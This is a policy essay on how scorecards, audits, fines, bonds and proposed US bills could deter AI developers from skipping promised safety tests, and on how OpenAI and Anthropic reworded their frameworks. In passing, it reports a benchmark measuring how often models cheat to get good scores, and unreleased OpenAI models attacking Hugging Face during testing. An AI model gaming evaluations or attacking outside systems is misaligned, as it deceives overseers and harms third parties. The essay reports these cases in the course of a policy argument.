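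For its Seoul Commitment Tracker, The Midas Project (2025) graded the sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments on whether they had published the policies they promised. It reported that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Six companies got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. A tracker like this comes closest to a penalty for a missed deliverable, because the grade depends on a specific promise with a deadline.

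In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues instead graded what companies had promised. They did the study at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI developers' risk management, and scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have made much better promises.

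A developer could raise its framework score by promising a test and then skip the test, so the score carries no penalty for breaking promises. But scores might still help indirectly if companies wrote clearer promises to improve them, because critics could then prove a breach more easily. Stelling and colleagues found that many promises were too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them.

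The broadest scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. The institute gave the experts public documents and the companies' answers to a survey, then averaged the experts' grades. In July, Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral got an F. The institute says it publishes the index to create "reputational pressure".

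The index covers so much, from military contracts to whistleblowing policies, that a single broken promise may barely change a company's grade. The choice of reviewers could also give companies a reason to dismiss the results. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, whose general counsel publicly rejected OpenAI's defence in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. The index averaged her grades with those of six other reviewers, so she could not have decided OpenAI's grade alone.

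Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, tests the models themselves. Its Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in late 2026, covers 17 benchmarks, one of which measures how often a model cheats to get a good score. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports a cheating rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A business choosing a model can use such figures directly, because a model that cheats may ruin the business's work. But a low rate doesn't show whether the developer ran the tests it had promised.

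### Whether bad publicity has changed anything

These scorecards grade companies but don't measure how many customers, recruits or investors a company loses after breaking a safety promise, so they don't show whether a breach has ever done much harm to an AI developer.

The cost to an AI developer would be hard to measure. Armour and colleagues needed a share price to measure reputational damage, and Anthropic had not yet applied to list its shares when most of the disputes of 2025 and 2026 began. Google and Meta are listed, but their large advertising businesses would hide any effect of a late model card on their share prices. Customers also switch between AI products whenever a better model comes out, so a fall in usage after a scandal might have nothing to do with the scandal.

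The limited indirect evidence mostly suggests that reputational pressure is weak. The Future of Life Institute found that the four highest-ranked companies in the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic has the highest grade, so a customer who left it over this would have to switch to a company with a lower one.

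Companies can also ignore the graders. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey. According to NDTV, when a reporter asked Mistral about coming last, the company replied that the index did not suit its approach to developing models. xAI did publish a fuller safety framework, but only about six months after the Midas Project publicised xAI's failure to deliver one.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks before the July index. But the institute noted that they did so as legal deadlines in the US and the EU approached, so these improvements may owe more to the law than to the grades. Still, the companies might have weakened their promises further if nobody had been grading them.

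### The argument over whether reputation is enough

The argument for relying on reputation is that companies want to look good to the people they depend on. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter hopes his tracker will start a "race to the top" on safety. If buyers can see which models are safer, a developer can win business by testing more carefully, without legislators having to decide which tests it should run.

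That argument works best for flaws that affect buyers. Kolter's example is a company that runs an open model on its own computers and wants to know that the model behaves well by default. Such a company has a strong reason to look at the results.

Critics object that a company benefits from a safety promise as soon as it makes one, whether or not it keeps it. Jimmy Pham, who manages programmes at the Midas Project, said governments and civil society must ensure that companies do not profit from promises they fail to keep. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the index's reviewers, said the race to build more capable models had become more extreme and that companies had backed away from promises to release them only with suitable safeguards. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) likewise concluded from the index that the voluntary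 system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

Even the Future of Life Institute, which grades developers publicly, recommends that OpenAI make the risk thresholds in its framework "externally enforceable". Enforcement would require someone with more power than a grader. On tests that protect outsiders, the critics have the stronger case. Public grades have not stopped the leading companies from weakening their promises to pause, and the research on pollution and money laundering gives little reason to expect the market to punish them for it.

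### Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public

A stock-market listing could make investors a more important source of pressure. Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026. US securities law allows investors to sue over materially misleading statements in the documents a company uses to sell its shares. If a listed developer told investors that it always completed its safety tests when it didn't, it would have misled its own shareholders.

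Investors can punish false claims severely. Karpoff, Lee and Martin's *Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008) examined companies that had misstated their finances. Damage to their reputations accounted for about two-thirds of the value they lost, and came to more than 7.5 times their legal penalties. A false claim about a safety test would probably cost a developer less, because investors use accounts to work out what a company is worth. They would care about the test mainly if skipping it could lead to lawsuits, lost customers or a ban on the model.

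Anthropic's public shareholders will also have almost no control over the company. Fortune reported in October that a trust elects a majority of the board, and that the seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. If executives skip a promised test, the other shareholders will not be able to vote them out. But they can sell their shares, which would lower the value of the founders' and employees' shares and make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money.

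However, giving shareholders more power might not make the company more careful. Many buy shares in an AI developer because they expect it to grow quickly, and a four-week delay may upset them more than a skipped test. The voting structure that protects executives from shareholders who object to a broken safety promise also helps them keep a promise that shareholders want broken.

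## How a penalty can be designed

Most fines in today's AI laws are too small to offset the gain from a rushed launch, and customers and investors have little reason to punish a developer for skipping a test that protects strangers. Legislators who want a stronger deterrent can change how large a penalty is, when it is due, who pays it, and whether it is a fine or an order. Some of these changes are in bills before the US Congress. Others come from road building, mining and accounting, and nobody appears to have tried them on an AI developer.

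### The amount

A fixed maximum, such as California's $1 million per violation, is simple to write into law, and a company knows in advance what it risks. But the same sum could hurt a small developer badly and hardly matter to a large one.

The EU deals with this by setting its maximum fine as a share of revenue. That maximum grows with the company's revenue, but not with what the company gained from the breach. The hypothetical developer with revenue of $30 billion would risk the same $900 million whether skipping a test earned it $10 million or $5 billion. A fine based on revenue is also a weak deterrent for a young developer that has raised billions from investors but sold very little.

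Disgorgement sets the penalty equal to the company's gain. However, a company that loses its gain only when caught still comes out ahead on average. If skipping a test earns $100 million and the chance of a penalty is 20%, disgorgement has an expected cost of only $20 million. To deter the company, a court would have to take more than five times the gain.

US insider-trading law uses a multiple of this kind. A court can order a trader to give up the profit and pay a penalty of up to three times that amount, so the trader risks losing four times the gain. That is enough to deter a risk-neutral trader if the chance of getting caught is above one in four.

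The hard part would be working out how much an AI developer gained by launching early. A law could count the model's revenue during the weeks saved as the gain. This would overstate the profit, since some customers would have paid for the older model anyway, but the figure would be in the company's accounts.

### A charge for each day

Unlike a single fine, a daily charge gives a developer that has missed a deadline a reason to finish the work, because the total grows until the work is complete.

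Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed this for AI in July 2026. Their bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, much as SB 53 does. The maximum penalty would also be $1 million per violation, but each day a violation continues would count as a separate violation. OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card 87 days after releasing the model. A developer that was equally late with a report the Act required at launch could owe up to $87 million.

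The daily charge is a weaker deterrent against skipping a test. At $1 million a day, the penalty would take 100 days to match the hypothetical developer's $100 million gain, even if it were certain. With a 0.2 chance of a penalty, the expected penalty would take 500 days to match the gain. A court would also have to agree that the violation was continuing. Failing to file a report is clearly a continuing violation, but a developer that skipped a test could argue that it broke its promise only once, on launch day.

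Highway construction provides good evidence that companies respond to daily charges. In *Procurement Contracting with Time Incentives* (2011), the economists Gregory Lewis and Patrick Bajari studied contracts that California's transport department awarded between 2003 and 2008. For some projects, builders bid both a price and the number of days they would take. The state put a dollar value on each day, added the value of all the days bid to the price, and chose the lowest total. The winner then faced a charge for each day beyond its bid.

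Builders finished these projects 30% to 40% faster than similar projects under standard contracts, and the time this saved drivers was worth more than the extra cost to the state. In a later study of Minnesota highway contracts, *Moral Hazard, Incentive Contracts, and Risk* (2014), Lewis and Bajari estimated that more efficient deadlines and late charges would produce a gain of 22.5% of the contract value, counting reduced traffic delays.

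The highway contracts rewarded speed because drivers wanted the roads reopened. An AI developer already has strong reasons to hurry, and the public wants it to slow down. If a developer had to pay for each day a test ran past a fixed date, its testers would have one more reason to rush four weeks of work into two days. An inspector can check the thickness of a finished road, but a hurried safety test may look much like a careful one on paper.

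To avoid this, the charge should start only when the developer releases a model without the promised test, and stop when the developer finishes the test or withdraws the model. A developer that needs another month for testing would pay nothing if it delayed the release. Calendar deadlines still make sense for publications that don't depend on a launch, such as the safety framework that xAI delivered months late.

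### Damages agreed in advance

The late charges in highway contracts are a form of liquidated damages, a sum the parties agree in advance that one will owe the other for a particular breach. The injured party then has to prove only the breach, not how much money it lost. A company buying access to an AI model could ask for a clause requiring the developer to refund, for example, 10% of the price if it had not run a test described in the system card.

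In the United States, courts generally enforce a liquidated damages clause only if the agreed sum is a reasonable estimate of the loss, and refuse if its purpose is to punish. A bank that buys a coding model loses almost nothing when the developer skips a test of whether the model can help make biological weapons, so a sum large enough to deter the developer would probably be unenforceable. Liquidated damages are therefore best suited to tests that protect the customer, such as a test for data leaks. Legislators don't face this limit when they set a fine.

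### A bond for one promised test

A performance bond is money set aside that a company forfeits if it doesn't do the work it promised. In construction, an insurer usually guarantees the money for a fee, and if the insurer has to pay, it recovers the money from the builder. US law requires these bonds on large federal building projects.

Coal companies in the United States must also post bonds to guarantee that they will restore the land after mining. This is closer to the AI case because the work benefits neighbours rather than customers. A bond protects the public only if the company can't reach the money. Regulators allowed some large coal companies to back the promise with only their own finances, and several of those companies filed for bankruptcy in 2015 and 2016.

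A bond's main advantage is that it reverses the burden of proof. A regulator can collect a fine only by discovering and proving that a test is missing, whereas a developer gets its bond back only by proving that it ran the test. Suppose this raises the chance that a developer loses the money after skipping a test, from 0.2 to 0.95. A bond of just over $105 million would then outweigh a gain of $100 million, whereas the fine had to exceed $500 million.

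For the hypothetical four-week test, a bond could work like this:

1. Before testing starts, the developer deposits $110 million with an independent bank, along with a list of the steps that the test must include. It can't change the list later unless the regulator agrees.
2. The regulator assigns an outside auditor, who reads the test logs, interviews the testers and certifies whether the developer completed each step. The auditor does not judge whether the model is safe.
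3. The bank returns the money when it receives the certificate. If the developer releases the model without one, the bank pays the money into a public fund. A late test or an alarming result costs the developer nothing as long as it holds the model back.
4. If the developer disputes the auditor's decision, the bank keeps the money while a technical arbitrator decides, within 30 days, whether the developer completed the listed steps. Either side can then appeal to a court.

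The definition of a release needs care, because models can cause harm while only the developer's staff are using them. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. A bond for a test meant to prevent such an attack would have to forbid large-scale internal use until the certificate arrives.

If the developer could otherwise earn 8% a year on its money, tying up $110 million for three months would cost it about $2.2 million, which is small compared with the value of the launch. But if launching early were worth $5 billion, the bond would have to exceed $5.2 billion, and holding it for three months would cost over $100 million. Few developers could raise that much for every release. A bond also can't improve a weak promise, since a developer that lists only easy steps gets its money back after completing them.

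### Who pays

In the earlier example, a fine on the company had to exceed $5.5 billion to outweigh an executive's personal gain of $1.1 million from skipping a test. With the same 0.2 chance of punishment, a penalty on the executive would have to exceed only $5.5 million.

It is usually hard to show what an executive knew. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a framework, not yet a bill, that would require executives of AI companies to sign safety and compliance certifications every quarter under penalty of perjury, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Executives would probably ask the testers for written confirmation before signing, which would give the testers a chance to object and create a record that a prosecutor could use. Since 2002, US law has required the chief executives and finance chiefs of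 listed companies to certify the company's accounts, and they can go to prison if they knowingly certify false ones.

Personal liability has its own problems. A company might insure its executives or repay their fines unless the law forbids it. Executives might hold back harmless models to protect themselves, or have someone more junior sign. A signature also can't make an ambiguous promise clear. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI executive could have honestly certified that the company had followed its framework, because OpenAI read the framework differently from its critics.

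A board could get some of the same benefit without a new law by holding back launch bonuses until an auditor confirms that the promised work is complete. In the example, this would put $1 million of the executive's $1.1 million gain at risk without a court case. US-listed companies already have to recover executive bonuses that were based on misstated accounts. The board should leave the testers out of the scheme, though, because otherwise they would lose money by reporting that their work was unfinished.

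### Fining a developer or stopping a release

The FRONTIER Act would let the US attorney general ask a court for a corrective order, as California is already doing under its older laws. Such an order gets the missing test done, but if it comes after the launch, the developer keeps what it gained by launching early.

A stop on release removes the gain from launching early. If a developer can't launch until it has finished a test, skipping the test saves no time. The regulator doesn't need to know how much an early launch is worth or whether the company could afford a huge fine. A developer also can't accept the penalty and launch anyway, as it might with a fine.

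Mistakes do more harm, however. A court can refund a wrongful fine with interest, but it can't restore four weeks of a developer's lead over a rival. Customers also lose the use of the model in the meantime, and some may need it to find flaws in their own software.

How often a regulator makes such mistakes depends on what it has to prove. If a missing test is enough to stop a release, the regulator only has to check whether the developer did the work, and a developer that did it loses little extra time. If the regulator has to show that the model is dangerous, it needs much more evidence. A developer that skips the test may have no such evidence to hand over, so skipping the test could make the regulator less likely to stop the release.

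### The proposals before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three major proposals for regulating frontier AI that Congress had by 4 December 2026. None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. Lawmakers have also proposed a narrower bill on shutting models down, and Anthropic has circulated a draft of its own.

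| Proposal | Who could stop a model | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Secretary of Commerce | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| MONITOR Act | The government, by withholding approval | The developer has not obtained approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Secretary of Commerce | A release that seems unacceptably dangerous |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | A serious incident that the bill covers |
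| Anthropic's draft | A judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable and imminent catastrophic risk |

Only the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, clearly puts the burden of proof on the developer. A developer would gain nothing by skipping a test required for approval, because it couldn't release the model. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both require evidence of an imminent catastrophe, which a missing test does not provide.

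The July version of the FRONTIER Act has the most detailed fines. It would also apply the rate of $1 million per violation per day to the largest developers' dealings with their outside verifiers (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). If a verifier recommends corrections, the developer must describe what it has done or intends to do about them, and it can be fined for failing to reply. But a developer that replies and then does nothing may not be fined unless the Commerce Department makes the corrections mandatory through regulations or the developer has also broken its own framework.

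Defying an emergency order would cost a developer much more. PolicyRisk's summary of the bill lists a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and up to ten years in prison for wilful violations. The hypothetical developer gains about $3.6 million a day by launching four weeks early, so the maximum daily penalty would exceed its gain. The penalty would also be fairly certain, because the government would already know which model it had stopped and could see whether it was still on sale. If the early launch were worth $5 billion, or almost $180 million a day, deterrence would have to come mainly from the threat of prison.

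These amounts may change, because Trahan has since revised the bill and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Hashim and colleagues consider the new version the least prescriptive of the three because it has no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest in checking a developer's work. Government evaluators inside AI companies would test models before release or internal use, and developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The sponsors promised civil penalties but gave no amount (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues give no amounts for this proposal or the MONITOR Act either. They note that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, although the power to issue emergency orders would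 begin almost immediately. In 18 months, a developer with a 26-week release cycle would launch three models.

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down. It sets penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. But it covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing and involve systems offered to third parties. The attack began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it.

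Anthropic's draft, which became public in October, would let the government stop a model only if the model posed a risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or injuries. No agency could suspend a model by itself; the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge. These details come from Mehr News' *تلاش آنتروپیک برای دخالت در قانونگذاری هوش مصنوعی*, an Iranian report based on Reuters and Politico. The report mentions no fines.

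On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a broader outline for legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, it included government authority to block unsafe models and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build its successor. A fixed wait would remove much of the reason to rush a test, because finishing early would not let the developer start the next model sooner. Critics told the outlet that the proposal would still fail to stop the most dangerous advances.

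### Objections to stopping releases

One objection is that mandatory reviews would keep useful models from the people who need them. The American AI Security Act, a bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model before release, extendable by another 30. If every developer had to wait the full 60 days, customers would always be using models about two months older than they could have been.

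That is a significant drawback, but developers already accept delays of similar length when they think the reason is good enough. Amodei said Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Unnecessary delays are harder to defend, and a rule that covers every release will cause many of them.

A regulator can also decide wrongly or fail to decide in time. Under Gottheimer's bill, a developer may release its model if the government misses the deadline (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a similar deadline in another proposal, under which the government's testing centre, CAISI, would evaluate models before release. It argued that such a rule binds developers only as far as CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up. Without a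 deadline, however, an understaffed agency could hold up a safe model indefinitely.

Anthropic's requirement for a judge guards against officials who stop a model carelessly or for political reasons. But judges are no better than officials at assessing a model, and a hearing takes time. The July FRONTIER Act instead lets the Secretary of Commerce issue a provisional order first, with court review afterwards. According to PolicyRisk, the order would lapse after about 45 days. This seems better for an imminent danger, because a delay could be disastrous and a wrongful stop would be short. The case for going to a judge first is stronger when a developer misses a test and there is no sign of danger.

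A third worry is that large developers will shape the rules to keep out smaller ones. Bonds and licences favour companies with plenty of cash and lawyers, and Anthropic's draft shows that leading developers try to write the rules. The July FRONTIER Act reduces this problem by exempting smaller companies from its heavier duties. Annual audits would apply only to developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million over the previous three years. Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier would apply only to those above $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue.

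The industry doesn't always welcome such rules. An earlier draft of the bill met resistance over its auditing and data-sharing requirements, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. If these requirements mainly protected large developers, those developers would have less reason to resist them.

### Outside auditors

Before any penalty can apply, someone has to establish that the promised work is missing. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has given developers until 31 December to hire the external auditors they promised in September's accord with President Trump. But the accord is voluntary. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) wants audits to be mandatory for all frontier developers. AVERI's Nat Purser argues in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*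 (2026) that models become harder to oversee as they become more powerful.

The July FRONTIER Act would require an annual audit of whether a large developer had followed its framework. The auditor would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would have to describe any material departure from the framework, along with the developer's explanation for it. METR's reviewers, by contrast, sometimes saw only what Anthropic had chosen to write down.

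An annual audit might not reveal a skipped test until a year after the launch. Daily charges make this delay less harmful because the penalty grows with it. If a court treated the missing test as a continuing violation and imposed the maximum for each day, the developer would owe $365 million after a year. The expected penalty would then exceed the $100 million gain if the chance of paying was above 0.27, which seems achievable if an auditor looks specifically for departures from the framework.

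How much an auditor can find depends on access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company gives them. The paper recommends the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At that level, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and look at the company as a whole. They could also see records of how a developer divides its computing power. Such records might have settled the dispute over OpenAI's pledge to its superalignment team.

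Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels technically and organisationally out of reach for now. So for the next few years, audits are likely to be better at catching a developer that quietly skipped a test than one that forged its logs.

Auditors also need to be independent. Both the July FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft let developers pay the people who assess them, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. An auditor may still worry about next year's contract. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. They also want a non-profit body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees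 the accountants of US-listed companies. Brundage works at AVERI, Purser's institute, so the paper's support for mandatory audits is not independent of Purser's.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to make. This would give verifiers a reason to report problems even when the developer pays them. However, the bill would also protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which would remove another reason to be careful.

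### Lower penalties for developers that report themselves

Employees will often know about a skipped test long before an auditor does. A regulator can encourage a developer to report its own breach by reducing the penalty if it does. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed that this need not weaken deterrence. An offender who reports can pay roughly the expected penalty for staying silent, which is the full penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught, and the state saves the cost of an investigation.

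Suppose the fine for the hypothetical skipped test is $600 million and the chance of a penalty is 0.2, so the expected penalty is $120 million. If the regulator reduces the fine to $110 million for developers that report themselves, a developer that has already skipped the test will do better to report it. But it would have done better still to run the test, because skipping it gained only $100 million. The reduced fine therefore still deters developers from skipping the test, even though the discount is more than 80%.

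If a developer gains $100 million by skipping a promised test, reducing its fine to $50 million because it confessed would be a mistake, since it would keep half its gain. The US Environmental Protection Agency guards against this by waiving or cutting only the punitive part of a fine for companies that promptly disclose and correct a violation. It can still collect whatever they gained by breaking the rules.

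Self-reporting also depends on the chance of getting caught. If the developer's executives think the chance of a penalty is only 0.1, they expect to lose $60 million by staying silent, so they will skip the test and say nothing. An annual audit could change that calculation by making discovery more likely. The July FRONTIER Act's penalty clauses for breaking a framework include no discount for self-reporting, but their daily charges could still give a developer a reason to find a missing test early and complete it, because the charges would then stop.

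## How penalties change what developers promise and disclose

A developer can lower its expected penalty by promising less, without doing any more safety work. If most developers respond this way, a law that punishes broken promises could leave the public with weaker promises and less information than before.

The argument has three premises: companies choose whether to make a promise, they choose its wording, and a precise promise is riskier for them than a vague one. Earlier disputes support the third premise, since OpenAI's loose wording on autonomy left it much more room to argue than xAI had with its numerical limit on lying. The second premise mostly holds too, because California's SB 53 lets companies choose their tests.

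The model by Han and colleagues assumes that developers can refuse to promise anything. That assumption is weaker under SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a framework, though they can still put very little in it.

A fine can be too small to make a company run a safety test but still large enough to make its lawyers delete the promise to run it. If skipping a test could earn the company $100 million, a $1 million fine may not stop it from skipping the test. But the company still has a reason to delete the promise, because doing so costs almost nothing and avoids the fine.

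### Four ways to respond

Promising less is the most transparent way for developers to respond to penalties. If a company deletes a test from its framework, the public loses a promise, but anyone who compares the two versions can see the change and learn what the company actually intends to do.

Vague wording is harder to spot, because the promise still seems to be there. Suppose vague wording halves a regulator's chance of winning a case, which cuts the overall chance of a penalty from 0.2 to 0.1. The fine needed to offset a $100 million gain would then double from $500 million to $1 billion.

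A company facing penalties can also hide its failures. In the history of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) lists several small failures that it admitted in October 2024. For example, it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Nobody could have fined Anthropic for breaking that policy in 2024. If each admission could cost $1 million, a company's lawyers might advise it to say nothing.

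Finally, a company can skip the work and treat the fine as the price of launching on time. The best-known evidence for this "price effect" comes from a study of parents.

### The day-care experiment

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. When parents came late, a teacher had to stay behind with their children. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late pickups. Then six randomly chosen centres began charging 10 shekels, less than $3, for each child whose parents were at least ten minutes late. The other four charged nothing.

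| Average late pickups per centre each week | Weeks 1–4, before the fine | Weeks 5–16, with the fine | Weeks 17–20, after the fine ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres that introduced the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres that did not | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late pickups doubled at the centres with the fine and stayed high after the centres dropped it.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer one possible explanation based on what parents learned from the fine. The parents' contracts mentioned no consequence for lateness, so parents may have worried that a centre would eventually do something serious, such as refusing to take their child. Parents could infer from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen. Lateness rose gradually over several weeks, which fits the idea that parents were testing how the centres would react.

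The more famous explanation, as Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues describe it in *Is a Fine Still a Price*, is that the fine turned the extra care into something parents could buy, which displaced their earlier social reasons for arriving on time.

The fine that backfired in Gneezy and Rustichini's study was about the price of half an hour of babysitting. They thought a very large fine would probably stop parents from coming late.

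A French city later got the opposite result when it fined late parents at its municipal day-care centres. The city had involved parents in planning the fine and justified it by the trouble that lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the city could exclude the child as a last resort, so parents had no reason to think that a small payment was the worst that could happen.

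### Whether companies would behave like the parents

The explanation based on conscience applies less directly to a company, which may have treated its safety promises as a business cost all along, but its employees do have consciences. A tester who objects to skipping a promised test may have more influence if colleagues see skipping it as breaking their word than if the finance department has already budgeted $1 million for the penalty.

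The explanation based on information, that people learn from a fine how severe the penalty can be, applies more easily to AI developers. Before SB 53, a developer could only guess what would happen if it broke a safety promise. Now it knows that the maximum fine under that law is $1 million. But California is suing OpenAI under older laws, so executives would be wrong to conclude that this fine is the worst that can happen.

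The parents also knew they would have to pay every time, while a developer that skips a test may expect not to be caught. There are no known fines for missed safety work, so there is no direct evidence of a price effect in AI. There is more evidence about how companies have rewritten their promises.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic rewrote their promises

After California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote a document to satisfy the law, separate from the safety frameworks they had revised in spring 2025. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic announced that a new Frontier Compliance Framework would cover its legal duties, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. OpenAI followed with its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. OpenAI (2026) said its Preparedness Framework would still include practices that went beyond legal requirements.

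The table compares the companies' promises in spring 2025 with those they had made by July 2026.

| Promise | Spring 2025 | By July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: models with the most dangerous abilities | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards | In the new legal document, no deployment if the risk is unacceptable, but no explicit halt to development |
| OpenAI: how much harm counts | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | In the legal document, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
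| Anthropic: safeguards not ready in time | Restrict the model and pause training of equally capable or stronger ones | A required delay only in certain cases that depend on its rivals |
| Anthropic: existing protections against misuse for biological weapons | Could be lowered if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones | Maintained whatever rivals do |
| Anthropic: reports on risk | Summaries when it deploys a model | Also a full report every three to six months, covering some internal models |

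The separate documents are the clearest sign that the law affected what companies promise. OpenAI's promise to halt development is in the voluntary Preparedness Framework. In its legal document, OpenAI describes nearly the same level of danger from cyberattacks but doesn't repeat that promise. It also says that it "may" seek advice from outside experts, and a commitment worded that way is hard to breach.

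It is unclear whether this separation protects a company from a fine. OpenAI says the two documents together describe its practices and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who makes decisions. A court might therefore treat both as the framework that SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow. A misleading statement in either document could also lead to a penalty.

A company that can set ambitious goals in a voluntary document without risking a fine may be more willing to publish them and admit when it falls short. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) takes this approach with a roadmap of safety goals that the company calls "not hard commitments" but promises to grade in public.

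The law also broadened some promises. OpenAI's lower threshold for harm matches SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. In April 2025, OpenAI had stopped tracking manipulation in its Preparedness Framework and said it would address it through its terms of service and monitoring, Fortune reported. Manipulation returned in the legal document because the EU code requires companies to consider it. But OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and sets no levels of danger for manipulation, so the promise is hard to test.

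Anthropic's changes on disclosure are mixed. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to periodically release information about internal reports of possible non-compliance. In the governance section of the July 2026 version, it says only that it "may" tell the public about a confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. Its internal rules became firmer. Staff can now choose who receives their report, and the board gets quarterly updates on all such reports, whether or not an investigation confirms them.

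### Competition, new evidence and promises coming due

When Anthropic published its compliance framework in December 2025, it said SB 53 ensured that companies could not quietly abandon their commitments as competition intensified. Two months later, it openly dropped its promise to pause, but that promise was in a document it had already described as voluntary.

Fear of a fine was therefore probably not the main reason, since Anthropic had already reduced that risk by moving its legal duties under SB 53 to another document. The reasons Anthropic (2026) gave were that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. It also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace.

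Good evidence supports the problem with thresholds. Anthropic's models passed most of its quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high, and slower laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished. This justifies changing how a company measures danger, but does not by itself justify dropping a promise to pause, since a company could also respond to uncertainty by waiting.

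Competition explains more than penalties do, and its effects began before the law. OpenAI added its clause about careless rivals five months before California enacted SB 53, and Anthropic had broadened a similar clause in October 2024. When OpenAI explained its April 2025 revision, it mentioned more frequent releases, which required faster tests, and the growing number of companies building advanced models, but not fines.

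Vague wording was also common before SB 53 took effect. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve frameworks they reviewed used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including pausing development. Companies evidently prefer flexible commitments even when nobody can fine them.

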